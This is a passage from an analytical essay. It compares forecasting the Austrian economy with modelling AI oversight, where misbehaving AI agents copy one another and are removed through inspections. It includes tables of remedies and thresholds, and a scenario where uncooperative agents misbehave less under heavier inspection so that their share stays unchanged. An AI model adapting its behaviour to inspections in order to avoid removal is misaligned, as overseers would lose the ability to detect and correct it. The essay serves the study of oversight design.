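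Researchers disagree about why such models work. The 2024 forecasting paper credits more realistic rules, detailed data and systematic calibration. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) credits the input–output table, which records what each of 64 industries buys from the others. The 2026 paper claims that its own rival model of Austria forecasts competitively with a similar table, very different rules for its agents and a tiny fraction of the computing. If the paper is right about the table, the forecasts depend little on how the simulated people and firms behave. A stronger test would keep the rules and replace the table with a worse one.

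Three conditions helped in Austria, and AI oversight meets them only in part.

| Condition | Austrian economy | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Long data series | Decades of quarterly figures | A few years of audits, mostly of models since replaced |
| Stable accounting rules | Official statistics with shared definitions | Definitions of misbehaviour, test scenarios and judges that keep changing |
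| Repeated scoring | New figures every quarter | Possible for daily catches, but not for where the uncooperative share ends up |

The 2024 forecasting paper, for instance, calibrated its model on 81 quarters of data, while EleutherAI had only five system cards from which to estimate how fast developers fix misbehaviour. Repeated scoring is the easiest condition to improve. A company could forecast each month's flags, catches and resets, then check the forecast, keeping its definitions the same throughout. But the statistics office publishes an estimate of output, whereas nobody can work out the uncooperative share from a company's records without knowing how much misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

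### Does ranking need less accuracy?

Modellers can reply that they don't need to forecast absolute levels of failure. A company with a limited budget wants to know which remedy works best and roughly where danger begins, and an error that raises every forecast equally doesn't change how the remedies rank.

The oversight model can be used to test this. The table shows what the model predicts for 2,000 agents under three remedies, using each of the four pairs of copying and leakage values that reproduced a share of 3.1% with 1,000 agents.

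| Copying, β | No remedy | Halve leakage | Halve copying | Double inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.1% | 6% | 3.1% |
| 0.03 | 11% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 23% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.08254 | 52% | 52% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The reply is partly right. Doubling inspections ranks first or ties for first in every row, so the company could choose it without knowing β, even though the forecasts without a remedy range from 6% to 52%. But if the company couldn't afford more inspections, it would have to choose between reducing leakage and reducing copying, and the ranking of those two reverses as β rises.

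Thresholds are harder to predict. Copying outpaces removal above 80/β agents, which is about 2,700 agents if β is 0.03, 1,600 if it is 0.05 and 970 if it is 0.08254. With no copying, there is no threshold. Predicting the threshold therefore takes as much knowledge of β as predicting the level. EleutherAI's model has the same problem with its fix rate, whose plausible range includes values at which the central case fails completely.

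Even the robust ranking assumes that agents behave the same when inspections increase. If doubling the inspections led uncooperative agents to misbehave half as often, the number of harmful acts would halve, but the removal rate would not change. The uncooperative share would therefore be as high as with no remedy, and the last column would be identical to the one for no remedy.

Ranking policies can thus demand more of a model than forecasting does, because the ranking depends on how agents respond to something new. The Austrian model's record doesn't test those responses if its accuracy comes from the input–output table. A match with overall behaviour doesn't test them either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in repeated cooperation games on networks, and found that the agents resembled people as a group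 but not as individuals. To find out whether more inspection would work, the company would have to double it for some teams but not others, then audit both groups' full logs for misbehaviour that the daily reviewers missed.
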